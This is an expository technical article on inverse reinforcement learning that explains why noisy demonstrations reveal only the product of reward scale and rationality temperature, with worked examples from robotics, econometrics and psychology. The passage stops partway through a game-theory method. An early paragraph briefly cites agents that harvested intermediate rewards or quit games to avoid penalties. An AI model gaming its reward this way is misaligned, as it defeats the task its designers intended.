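# Identifying Reward Scale and Rationality Temperature from Noisy Demonstrations

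## The noisy choice model and its parameters

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behavior of a demonstrator, a person or machine performing a task. The reward function gives each state and action a number for how good it is for the demonstrator. Real demonstrators are inconsistent, so most methods model them as noisy choosers who pick better options with exponentially higher probability. The rationality coefficient β sets how noisy they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at large β they almost always choose the best option. The inverse of β is the temperature, τ = 1/β. Identifying reward scale and temperature means recovering from the demonstrations both how much the demonstrator has at stake and how noisily they choose. This is hard because β enters the model only as a multiplier of the reward.

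People infer rewards because hand-written ones so often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) collects cases of agents that kept harvesting intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or that quit a game early to avoid penalties. An expert can sometimes show a robot the task more easily or safely than a programmer can encode it (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Kaufmann and colleagues are more sceptical of demonstrations, because people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine,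 and demonstrations do not generally determine a reward robustly.

The task needs a model of mistakes so that an odd choice can count against a reward function without ruling it out. If the observer assumes that the demonstrator never errs, each choice implies that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other option on offer. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the noisy model reduces to exactly these inequalities as β goes to infinity. If a commuter then takes the motorway on Monday and the back road on Tuesday, in the same traffic, the observer must conclude that the two routes are equally good. After enough slips of this kind, the only reward function that fits the choices is one that is the same everywhere. Economists faced the same problem, because the optimal plan in a standard decision problem generally picks one action in each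 state with certainty, and the theory gives any other action probability zero.

### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average discounted sum of rewards it earns.

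Most actions matter for what they lead to, so a choice model needs a number for an action that includes the future. The optimal value Q* is the reward now plus the discounted value of the best possible continuation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. A second version, the soft value, gives credit for the number of good continuations as well as for the best one. It puts a smooth function where the maximum was:

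Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ)

With two actions worth 1 each and τ = 1, V_soft is 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, whereas the ordinary maximum is 1. The bonus over the maximum vanishes as τ goes to 0, and the soft value then becomes Q*. The bonus arises because the soft policy maximises expected reward plus τ times the entropy of its choices, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is the standard measure of randomness.

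### Four forms of the choice rule

The simplest case is a single choice with no future to worry about. The probability of option c is

P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

with the sum over all the options. Take one option worth 2 and another worth 1, with β = 1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the demonstrator picks the better option 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. For two options A and B the rule simplifies to

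P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

and this is the usual model of pairwise comparison, in which a person looks at two robot motions, say, and reports which is better. Only the difference in reward counts. Options worth 102 and 101 give the same 73 and 27. The effect of β on the example is steep at first and then flattens:

| β | Option worth 2 | Option worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
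| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

A negative β describes a demonstrator who favours the worse option; at −1 the 73 and the 27 change places.

The rule is sensitive to the list of options. Adding an exact copy of the better option raises the probability that the demonstrator picks one of the two copies to 84%, from 73% for the single original, even though their preferences and care are unchanged. The observer knows the list in a questionnaire, but in a demonstration it consists of everything the demonstrator could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer can get this implicit set wrong and infer a worse reward as a result.

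For a sequence of decisions, one can apply the rule in each state with Q* in place of the reward. This gives the Boltzmann-rational policy, in which π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Oddly, this policy assumes that the demonstrator rates each action as if every later action will be optimal, even though the later actions are also noisy. The maximum-causal-entropy policy avoids this mismatch by using soft values throughout, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(βQ_soft(s, a)). A trajectory model instead assigns each trajectory ξ, a complete sequence of states and actions, a probability proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward.

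These models can differ on a road with two forks. At the first fork, the left branch leads straight to a goal worth 1, and the right branch leads to a second fork, where each branch leads to a goal worth 1. The three routes are therefore equally good. Take β = 1 and no discounting. Under the Boltzmann-rational policy, left and right are both worth 1, so the left route has probability 1/2 and each right-hand route has probability 1/4. Under the maximum-causal-entropy policy, right is worth 1.69 and is chosen with probability 2/3, so each route has probability 1/3, as it does under the trajectory model. Rawat and Rust list the first result as a defect, "label bias", an undue preference for paths with fewer branches. Whether it is a defect surely depends on the demonstrator. A driver who decides junction by junction, looking only for the best way on, might well choose left and right equally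 often at the first fork.

The trajectory model and the causal-entropy model agree when actions have certain outcomes, but they can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 2 or 0 on a coin toss. Both have an expected reward of 1, so the maximum-causal-entropy policy chooses each half the time. But a trajectory model that multiplies each outcome's probability by its exponentiated reward chooses the gamble 61% of the time, because the reward of 2 has such a large exponential weight. It is as though the demonstrator could influence the coin toss. Rawat and Rust trace this risk-seeking bias to the entropy of trajectories, which includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the choices. A value of β fitted under one form of the choice rule therefore needs to be checked before it is used in another, even when the reward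 function is the same.

### What β could stand for

In economics, the noise can come from rewards the observer can't see rather than from mistakes. The demonstrator adds a private shock to each option's reward and always picks the option with the largest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, the demonstrator's choices follow exactly the rule above, and β is the inverse of the distribution's spread parameter σ. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, σ = 1 gives each shock a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than the gap between the rewards, so the demonstrator often picks the lower-reward option.

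If new shocks are drawn at every step, the argument extends to sequences of choices and yields the soft values. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' model and the maximum-causal-entropy policy then give identical probabilities, though the two fields interpret the entropy bonus differently. In economics, it is the average shock the demonstrator gains by choosing well. In machine learning, it is a preference for randomness itself, which Rawat and Rust see no clear reason for people to have. They also mention work by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures the cost of learning about the options before choosing. The Gumbel distribution is used largely for convenience, since normally distributed shocks would be just as natural but give no closed formula.

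Jeon and colleagues reach the same rule from limited ability. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, that is, settle for something good enough. Let the demonstrator's average reward fall short of the best available reward by an amount ε. Many distributions over the options satisfy this condition, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, on the ground that it builds in nothing beyond the condition. The quantity to maximise is

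−Σ P(c) log P(c) + β(Σ P(c)R(c) − (max R − ε)) + λ(Σ P(c) − 1)

where β and λ are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that enforce the shortfall and make the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative for each P(c) to zero gives −log P(c) − 1 + βR(c) + λ = 0, and so P(c) is proportional to exp(βR(c)). The rationality coefficient is the multiplier on the reward condition. Average reward rises steadily with β (unless all options are equally good), so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. As the shortfall goes to zero, β goes to infinity. The shortfall of a random chooser gives β = 0, and as the shortfall approaches its maximum, best reward minus worst, β goes to minus infinity. In the two-option example β = log((1 − ε)/ε), and β = 1 matches an average loss of 0.27.

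From this Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's chooser takes an option above a threshold, whereas the derivation constrains only the average reward, and its exponential form comes from the observer's decision to assume nothing else. A fixed ε and a fixed β are also different hypotheses about a person. If the stakes in the example were ten times larger, with options worth 20 and 10, a demonstrator with a β of 1 would err about once in 22,000 choices and lose 0.0005 on average. A demonstrator who still lost 0.27 on average would have a β of 0.36. Holding β constant therefore means assuming that errors become very rare as stakes rise, which may or may not be true of a particular demonstrator.

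A more informal interpretation is that β measures skill. Jeon and colleagues use this interpretation when they allow a separate coefficient for each kind of feedback. A person may know what a robot arm should do and still correct it badly because the arm is heavy and awkward. Under this interpretation, β describes a person doing a particular task with particular equipment, so there is no reason to expect the same value when that person switches from pushing the arm to comparing two videos of it.

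The last reading treats β as a description of the observer rather than the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), write β as α and define it as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. It then determines how fast the observer learns. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, or the reverse. With β = 1, seeing the demonstrator choose A once raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%. With β = 5, the same choice raises it to 99.3%, so an observer who sets β too high becomes too certain on too little evidence. Some roboticists also use a low β as a warning that their own model fits the person badly.

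All these interpretations of β lead to the same formula, so choice data alone will seldom distinguish between them. But they imply that β should change under different conditions. If β reflects unobserved shocks, an observer who starts recording the weather and roadworks should find a higher β for the same commuters, even though they have not become more careful. If β reflects skill, it should rise with practice.

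### Origins and notation

The formula predates its use in machine learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. This implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. Writing the weight as exp(βR) gives the rule for single choices. The duplicated option above is the standard counterexample to Luce's axiom. Daniel McFadden derived the econometric version from random shocks to utility in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of decisions in 1987.

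Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 without a noise model. They looked for a reward under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir replaced the margin with a probability. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy, so that each observed action is independent of the others given the reward, and the probability of a whole record is proportional to the exponential of α times the summed Q* values. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the probabilities should also be conditional on α, but they treat α as given for simplicity. Estimating rationality along with reward requires treating α as unknown.

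Their experiments used random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated demonstrators. One had stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither chose actions according to the Boltzmann model, yet the method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is a good sign for the noise model in general, but it is little evidence about the choice of α, because Ng and Russell's algorithm has no such parameter.

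A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a single distribution over whole trajectories, normalised once for the entire set instead of state by state. Lecture slides for the course *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics* write it as exp(R(ξ))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This form has no β because of how it is derived. The satisficing argument constrains average reward, and β is the multiplier on that constraint. Ziebart and colleagues instead require the model's average for each feature, a measurable quantity such as distance driven or number of turns, to match the demonstrator's. Each feature gets a multiplier, and these multipliers are the reward weights. No constraint remains to produce a separate β, so it is 1 by construction, and a careful demonstrator has larger weights. Ziebart and other colleagues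 replaced trajectory entropy with causal entropy in 2010.

From here on, β multiplies the reward, τ is 1/β, γ is the discount factor and ξ is a trajectory. Notation varies across published work. Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor and σ for the temperature, Ramachandran and Amir write α for what is β here, and the *CSC2626* slides use τ for a trajectory. Some authors write β for the temperature, so that a larger β means a noisier demonstrator. Before comparing two published values, it is worth checking whether the coefficient multiplies or divides the reward, and whether it acts on Q*, soft values or whole trajectories.

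## Why behaviour reveals only the product of rationality and reward

In a single choice, β appears only in the product βR, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The same trade-off holds for a sequence of decisions, though it is less obvious there because the demonstrator compares soft values, which include the future and depend on the temperature as well as the reward. For every c above 0, a demonstrator with reward cR and coefficient β/c acts exactly like one with reward R and coefficient β in every state.

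### The proof

The Boltzmann-rational policy is the easier case, since Q* does not depend on β. Multiplying both sides of the equation for Q* by c gives

cQ*(s, a) = cR(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max cQ*(s′, a′)

The c can go inside the maximum because multiplying by a positive number does not change which action is best. The result is the equation for the optimal values under the reward cR. For γ below 1 it has only one solution, so those optimal values are cQ*. The new policy depends on (β/c) × cQ*, which equals βQ*, as before.

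For the maximum-causal-entropy policy, the temperature has to grow with the reward, from τ to cτ, which is the same as β shrinking to β/c. Take a task with a last step and work backwards from the end. Let Q and V be the soft values at some step under R and τ, let V_next be the soft value one step later, and let a tilde mark the same quantities under cR and cτ. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so both versions of V are 0 and Ṽ = cV holds trivially. Now suppose Ṽ_next = cV_next. Then

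Q̃(s, a) = cR(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) cV_next(s′) = cQ(s, a)

Ṽ(s) = cτ log Σ exp(cQ(s, a)/(cτ)) = cτ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) = cV(s)

so the proportionality holds one step earlier too, and by repetition all the way back to the start. The policy at each step is proportional to exp(cQ/(cτ)), which equals exp(Q/τ), so it has not changed. If the task has no last step, let the end recede; with γ below 1 the values settle to limits and the proportionality carries over. The temperature cτ does two jobs in the second line. Inside the exponential it cancels the c on the values, and in front of the logarithm it makes the entropy bonus grow along with the reward. The proof needs both.

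The trade-off between rationality and reward scale also follows from the economists' model, in which a person chooses the option with the largest sum of reward and private shock. Multiplying every reward and shock by the same positive c doesn't change which option has the largest sum. This holds for any distribution of shocks, including the normal, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the exponential formula.

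Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take the temperature as known and show that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where v is any function of the state. Multiply τ and v by c, and the reward grows by c while π stays the same. The formula also implies that behaviour can never contradict a proposed temperature. Pick any τ, set v to 0, and the reward τ log π reproduces the observed policy, provided every action has some chance of being chosen.

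The free function v is a separate, additive ambiguity called potential shaping. It shifts reward between a state and its successors, and it would remain even if the observer knew β. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping is the only ambiguity left when β is known and the reward has the form R(s, a), so the scale cannot be identified only because β is unknown.

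Cao and colleagues show that the policies of demonstrators who share a reward but face two sufficiently different environments determine that reward up to an added constant. Earlier work by Amin and Singh, which has no entropy term, left both the constant and the scale undetermined. Cao and colleagues can determine the scale because they assume τ is known. If τ and all the values are multiplied by the same factor c, the two-environment equations still hold.

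### A two-step example

Suppose the demonstrator can stop for a reward of 1, or continue for a reward of 0 and then choose between rewards of 1 and 0, with no discounting. At τ = 1, the second choice has a soft value of log(e + 1), or 1.313, which is also the value of continuing. Stopping is worth 1, so the demonstrator continues with probability 3.718/(3.718 + 2.718) = 0.578. At the second choice, they take the reward of 1 with probability 0.731.

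Doubling all the rewards and τ makes stopping worth 2 and gives the second choice a soft value of 2 log(exp(2/2) + exp(0/2)) = 2.627, exactly twice what it was. Dividing these values by the new temperature gives 1 and 1.313, as before, so the demonstrator still continues with probability 0.578 and takes the better option with probability 0.731. An observer cannot tell the two demonstrators apart, even with a million such records.

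Doubling the rewards while keeping τ at 1 does change behaviour. The probability of taking the better option at the end rises to 0.881 because the difference in reward is larger. The probability of continuing falls to 0.532 because the bonus for having a second choice is smaller relative to the rewards.

### A flat likelihood

Let w be the list of reward weights that the observer wants to estimate, and let ℓ(w, β) be the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices. The proof says that ℓ(cw, β/c) = ℓ(w, β) for every possible record of behaviour. The likelihood surface therefore has a level ridge running through its highest point. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

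w · ∂ℓ/∂w − β ∂ℓ/∂β = 0

The slope along the ridge is zero for each single observation, and not just on average.

Statisticians measure how sharply data can pin down parameters with the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of these slopes; its inverse approximates the variance of the estimates. Since the slope in the direction (w, −β) is always zero, the matrix sends that direction to zero and has no inverse. Take two options whose rewards differ by d, and let p be the probability of choosing the better one. The matrix is then p(1 − p) times

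| | d | β |
|---|---|---|
| d | β² | βd |
| β | βd | d² |

and its determinant is proportional to β²d² − (βd)², which is zero. A thousand observations multiply every entry by a thousand, and the determinant stays at zero. The observer does learn the product very well. If the demonstrator picks the better option 731 times in 1,000, the estimate of βd is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.07.

Other kinds of feedback do not help separate β from the scale of the reward if their probabilities also depend only on the product of the two. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models two such kinds, comparisons between two trajectories and the moment at which a person stops a robot, as noisy choices whose probabilities depend only on β times the reward. If each kind of feedback has its own β, adding one adds an unknown as well as data.

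Fitting software will still return a value for β, and it may look plausible. Gradient ascent changes w and β in proportion to their slopes, so by the identity above it holds |w|² − β² constant as long as the steps are small. In the two-option example with 731 good choices in 1,000, a search that starts at d = 0.1 and β = 1 ends at β = 1.27, while one that starts at d = 0.1 and β = 3 ends at β = 3.02. Both fits have βd = 1 and the same likelihood, so the difference in β comes only from the starting point. Refitting from several starting points can reveal this problem. If the product βw is the same across fits but β varies, the data have not determined β.

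Approximating the likelihood makes the identification problem harder to notice. Chiou and Walker describe how simulation noise can mask such a problem in choice models whose weights vary between people. Where the true likelihood is flat, the noise adds small random variations that give it an apparent maximum. Methods that estimate the sum over trajectories by sampling presumably run the same risk.

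### Nearly perfect and nearly random choice

At the two extremes of β, choices don't reveal even the direction of the reward (its relative weights), contrary to what the argument has assumed so far.

A nearly perfect demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. Take options worth 3, 2 and 0 with β = 10. The demonstrator picks the middle option about once in 22,000 choices and the worst about once in ten trillion, so a record of ordinary length contains only the best option, and the observer cannot learn that the middle option is closer in value to the best than to the worst. No finite value of the product βd then maximises the likelihood, since a larger value always fits slightly better. A hundred correct choices out of a hundred support only a lower bound on βd, about 3.5 at the usual 95% level. In the limit of perfect choice, as Cao and colleagues note, a constant reward also fits,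 because it makes every action optimal.

Errors reveal the sizes of rewards. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons leave the reward less ambiguous than noiseless ones do, because the error rate shows how far apart two options are in reward, while a noiseless comparison shows only which has the higher reward. They add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

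At the other extreme, where β = 0, every reward function fits the observed choices equally well. A careful person who is indifferent between the options could also produce the same choices. When β is just above zero, the direction of the reward is identifiable in principle, but learning it takes many observations. With βd = 0.1, the demonstrator picks the better option 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 choices for the excess over 50% to reach two standard errors.

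### Models in which the trade-off fails

Some models of error separate noise from reward scale. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant does not change which action is best, so a change in reward scale cannot offset a change in ε. If such a demonstrator picks the worse of two options 27% of the time, ε must be 0.54. However, their behaviour contains no information about reward scale and little about the reward's direction, since they make serious errors as often as trivial ones.

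Within the exponential models, the trade-off between reward scale and rationality fails whenever the observer fixes in advance a quantity that should scale with the reward. The trade-off still holds if that quantity is unknown. For example, if the demonstrator also dislikes effort by an unknown amount, that amount can be rescaled along with the reward.

The weight on the entropy bonus is such a quantity, and it is easy to hold constant by accident. Ghosal and colleagues write the soft value as the policy's average of Q_soft − log π, whereas the maximum-causal-entropy policy requires the average of Q_soft − (1/β) log π. Read literally, their equation keeps the entropy weight at 1 for every β, while the demonstrator still chooses in proportion to exp(βQ_soft). If we double the rewards in the two-step example and halve β to 1/2, the second choice has an average reward of 1.462 and an entropy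 of 0.582. Continuing is then worth 2.044 and stopping is worth 2. Multiplying these values by β gives a probability of 0.506 that the demonstrator continues.

| Rewards | β | Entropy weight | Continues | Takes the better option at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.532 | 0.881 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.731 |

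The printed equation is probably a notational error. A demonstrator who valued entropy at a weight of 1 would do best to choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft), so the model is self-consistent only at β = 1, where the two versions agree. The discrepancy also matters less for that study than it might elsewhere, because Ghosal and colleagues estimate β from tasks with a known reward.

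Taken literally, the mistaken equation makes β identifiable from demonstrations alone. Suppose the second choice shows that β times the reward is 1. The log-odds of continuing at the first choice are then 0.582β − 0.269, so the observer can solve for β. This small change to the model appears to solve the identification problem.

A demonstrator who follows the ordinary maximum-causal-entropy policy, with β times the reward equal to 1, continues with probability 0.578 whether their β is 0.1 or 10. The observer solves the equation and gets β = 1 every time. A demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann-rational policy continues exactly half the time, since both branches are worth the same to them, and the observer gets β = 0.46 every time. The observer treats these values as rationality coefficients, but they measure how the demonstrator values having a choice later on and have nothing to do with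 how careful the demonstrator is.

This kind of identification is fragile because it depends entirely on a detail that the observer assumes and can seldom test with the data. It still produces narrow error bars when there is enough data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that the standard maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action positive probability, so the fitted reward is well defined even when the demonstrator decides in some other way, but it need not be the demonstrator's own. A constraint that the observer can check independently, such as a known monetary payment, is a much better basis for estimating scale than the exact form of a bonus.

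### The same problem in economics and psychology

Economists and marketing researchers call the single-choice rule the logit model and call β its scale parameter. In *Choice with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire writes the scale parameter as μ and the reward weights as β_k. He states that the data identify only the products μβ_k. Researchers usually set μ to 1. Bierlaire warns that an unidentified parameter still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a particular context.

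Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, complained that marketing researchers widely used these models but generally didn't recognise that the unit of utility is inversely related to the error variance. Suppose commuters in two cities have identical preferences, but choices in the second city are twice as noisy. A researcher who sets the scale to 1 in both might estimate coefficients of −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per pound in the first city, and −0.05 and −0.25 in the second. Comparing the per-minute coefficients directly would wrongly suggest that people in the second city mind delay half as much. The ratio of the two coefficients is still comparable because the scale cancels, and it values an hour at £12 in both cities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, adds the condition that time and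 cost must not be confounded with factors the researcher has left out.

The scale does not cancel out of predictions. If one route is ten minutes faster at the same price, the first set of weights gives it 73% of the commuters and the second gives it 62%. A planner who applies one city's weights to the other also applies the first city's noise level. The same problem can also arise between individuals in one sample. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is actually variation in scale.

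Psychologists face this problem when they model how people learn from rewards. In a standard model, a person keeps a running value V for each option and, after each outcome r, adds α(ρr − V) to it, where α is the learning rate and ρ is the person's sensitivity to reward. The person then chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(βV). If V starts at zero, doubling ρ doubles every later V, and halving β then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, conclude that the model is unidentified unless the researcher fixes either ρ or β. They write the identifiable combination as a ratio of ρ and β, but it follows from their learning rule that it is the product. The learning rate is identifiable either way.

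They also show that the choice of convention can change a scientific conclusion. They simulated 20 people trying to detect a faint signal, with a trait that affected only how much evidence each person required before reporting one. When the noise level was fixed at 1 for everyone, the analysis correctly linked the trait to the evidence requirement. When the signal strength was fixed at 1 instead, the trait correlated most strongly with the noise level, which could lead a researcher to conclude that the trait makes people noisier. Both versions fit the data equally well, so fit can't determine which convention to use. They recommend stating the units. β is measured per unit of reward, so a β of 2 means little unless the unit of reward is specified.

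In *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2018) analysed the choices of 68 combat veterans, 39 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. The veterans learned by trial and error which of two symbols usually led to the smaller loss of money. The model had both an inverse temperature and a reward sensitivity. Because the two "may not be uniquely identifiable", the researchers first fitted the temperature without the sensitivity, then fixed every veteran's temperature at the group mean while they estimated sensitivity. A veteran who chose more erratically than average would therefore tend to be estimated as less sensitive to losses.

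The confound in their model is only approximate. They applied the sensitivity multiplier only to the larger of the two possible outcomes, so a change in temperature could not fully offset it. The model also raised the learning rate after surprising outcomes, and it measured surprise in money against a starting value of 1 that doesn't scale with reward. With only 50 to 70 loss trials per person, fixing the temperature was probably wiser than relying on these details to separate it from sensitivity. The study's main finding, that surprise affects learning more in veterans with the disorder, does not depend directly on that separation. But an error in the fixed temperature could still affect the finding, because a wrong sensitivity changes the size of every surprise. Brown and colleagues report that they could recover the model's parameters from simulated choices, which is reassuring here only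 if the simulated people differed in temperature.

### Carelessness or low stakes

We therefore cannot tell from a fitted β alone whether a person was careless or had little at stake. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* (Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem, although it was not about stakes. The study analysed 150 people who played the same learning game twice, about twelve days apart, winning or losing a point on each trial. It fitted one family of models with an inverse temperature and another with a reward sensitivity. The two families should be equivalent when a single parameter covers both wins and losses and values start at zero.

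The researchers reported paying £1.25 plus a 50p performance bonus for the first session, and £1.25 plus a £1.25 bonus for the second to encourage people to come back. The models count a point as 1 in both sessions. If someone's fitted β rose in the second session, they might have become more careful with practice, or a point might have been worth more to them. From the same data, an analyst using the first family would report a change in choice consistency, and one using the second would report a change in sensitivity to reward.

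Two people who choose alike will still choose alike if the stakes are multiplied by the same factor for both, so this change does not help tell them apart. Suppose two quiz players each pick the better of two answers 73% of the time. One barely wants the prize but chooses carefully, with a reward gap of 0.2 and a β of 5, while the other wants it badly but chooses carelessly, with a gap of 5 and a β of 0.2. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable to each of them, the gaps grow to 2 and 50. The product of gap and β rises from 1 to 10 for both players, and both now almost never pick the worse answer.

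The distinction affects how to respond to the errors. A second look at each answer would greatly help the careless player, who wants the prize, but would do almost nothing for the player who barely wants it. Similarly, an owner who often steers a robot too close to a vase may not care much about the vase, or may care a great deal but find the arm hard to control. The owner's corrections alone show only that they respond weakly to the vase, and the strength of that response combines how much they care with how well they steer.

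## Estimating reward and temperature together under a normalisation or a prior

A demonstrator's choices determine only the product of the reward function and the rationality coefficient, so anyone who reports both has added an assumption. It may be a known reward size, a convention about the weights, a prior distribution, or a limit on the values that the software may try. Joint methods all learn the product from the choices, but they differ in how they divide it, and it helps to identify the step where each method does this.

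### Conventions for the size of a reward

Suppose a commuter's reward for a route is a weighted sum of two features, the distance it saves in kilometres and the tolls it saves in pounds. A large record of choices shows that β times the weights is (3, 4). The usual conventions divide this product as follows:

| Convention | Weights | β | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| β equals one | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Weights have length one | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.2 |
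| Weights sum to one | (0.43, 0.57) | 7 | 0.14 |
| Largest weight is one | (0.75, 1) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Each weight lies between 0 and 1 | (3/β, 4/β) | 4 or more | 0.25 or less |

Every row predicts the same choices and preserves the ratio of the weights, so a pound is always worth a third more than a kilometre. The last row differs because a bound on the weights rules out some values of β but does not select one, so a method that relies on bounds alone needs something else to produce a single answer.

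With β set to one, the fitted weights equal the product of β and the reward weights, which is exactly what the choices determine. An analyst can compare these fitted weights between people as strengths of response. Many papers adopt this convention by leaving the temperature out of the model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does. If the reward is the logarithm of the policy, a demonstrator who picks the better of two options 73% of the time gets rewards of −0.31 and −1.31, while one who picks it 99.3% of the time gets −0.01 and −5.01. The second person may only be more careful, but under this convention the whole difference counts as a difference in reward.

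*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses "normalisation" in a different sense, for a constraint that selects one reward among those related by potential shaping. The reward's scale still depends on the missing temperature.

Giving the weights a length of one works whatever their signs, but the resulting temperature depends on the units of the features. If the analyst measures distance in metres, the commuter's product becomes (0.003, 4), its length falls from 5 to 4, and τ rises from 0.2 to 0.25, even though the commuter's behaviour is the same. The effect is worse when comparing people. Suppose a second commuter responds to distance exactly as the first does but doesn't care about tolls, so the product is (3, 0). The second commuter's τ is 0.33 against the first's 0.2 when distance is in kilometres, and 333 against 0.25 when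 it is in metres, although the two behave identically whenever the tolls are equal. Standardising the features first, so that each has the same spread, removes the dependence on units but makes τ depend on the sample of routes used to measure the spread.

Making the weights sum to one is natural when they represent shares of a fixed amount of concern and everyone agrees which direction of each feature is good. The resulting weights depend on the features' units, and the normalisation fails when the signs are unknown. If the product is (3, −3), its entries sum to zero and cannot be normalised this way, and (2, −3) would need a negative temperature.

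The choice of normalisation matters when another part of the model relies on it. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) fits rewards and temperatures to the migrations of 79 white storks, and requires each reward to be centred and to have a norm, or overall size, of one. It sorts the trajectories into groups with different rewards and pairs every reward with the same short list of temperatures. Suppose two rewards with norm one have largest entries of 0.8 and 0.5, and both are paired with temperatures of 0.2 and 1. If the analyst instead sets the largest entry to one, the first group's temperatures become 0.25 and 1.25 and the second group's become 0.4 and 2, so the groups no longer share a list. The choice of norm is therefore part of the hypothesis about the birds, and a mixture that fits well under one norm might not fit under another.

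Using two conventions at once also adds a hypothesis. If the weights must have length one and β must be one, their product has length one, so no choice of weights can reproduce the commuter's (3, 4), which has length five.

### Least squares with a known reward size

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows the division especially clearly. It studies two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player chooses actions by the exponential rule, based on each action's average payoff against the opponent's actual mix of actions. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. The observer sees N plays and wants to estimate both the payoffs and the temperature, which the two players share.

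The method begins by counting how often each player takes each action. Let μ(a) be the first player's frequency for action a. Under the exponential rule, the log-odds of action a against a reference action, number 1, are the difference in average payoff divided by τ:

log(μ(a)/μ(1)) = (average payoff of a − average payoff of 1)/τ

Virk and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights θ. The difference in average payoff is then θ multiplied by a difference in average features, which the observer can calculate from the frequencies. Stacking one such equation for every non-reference action of either player gives

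Xθ = τy

where X holds the differences in average features and y the log-odds. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations. Multiplying θ and τ by the same number leaves them all true.

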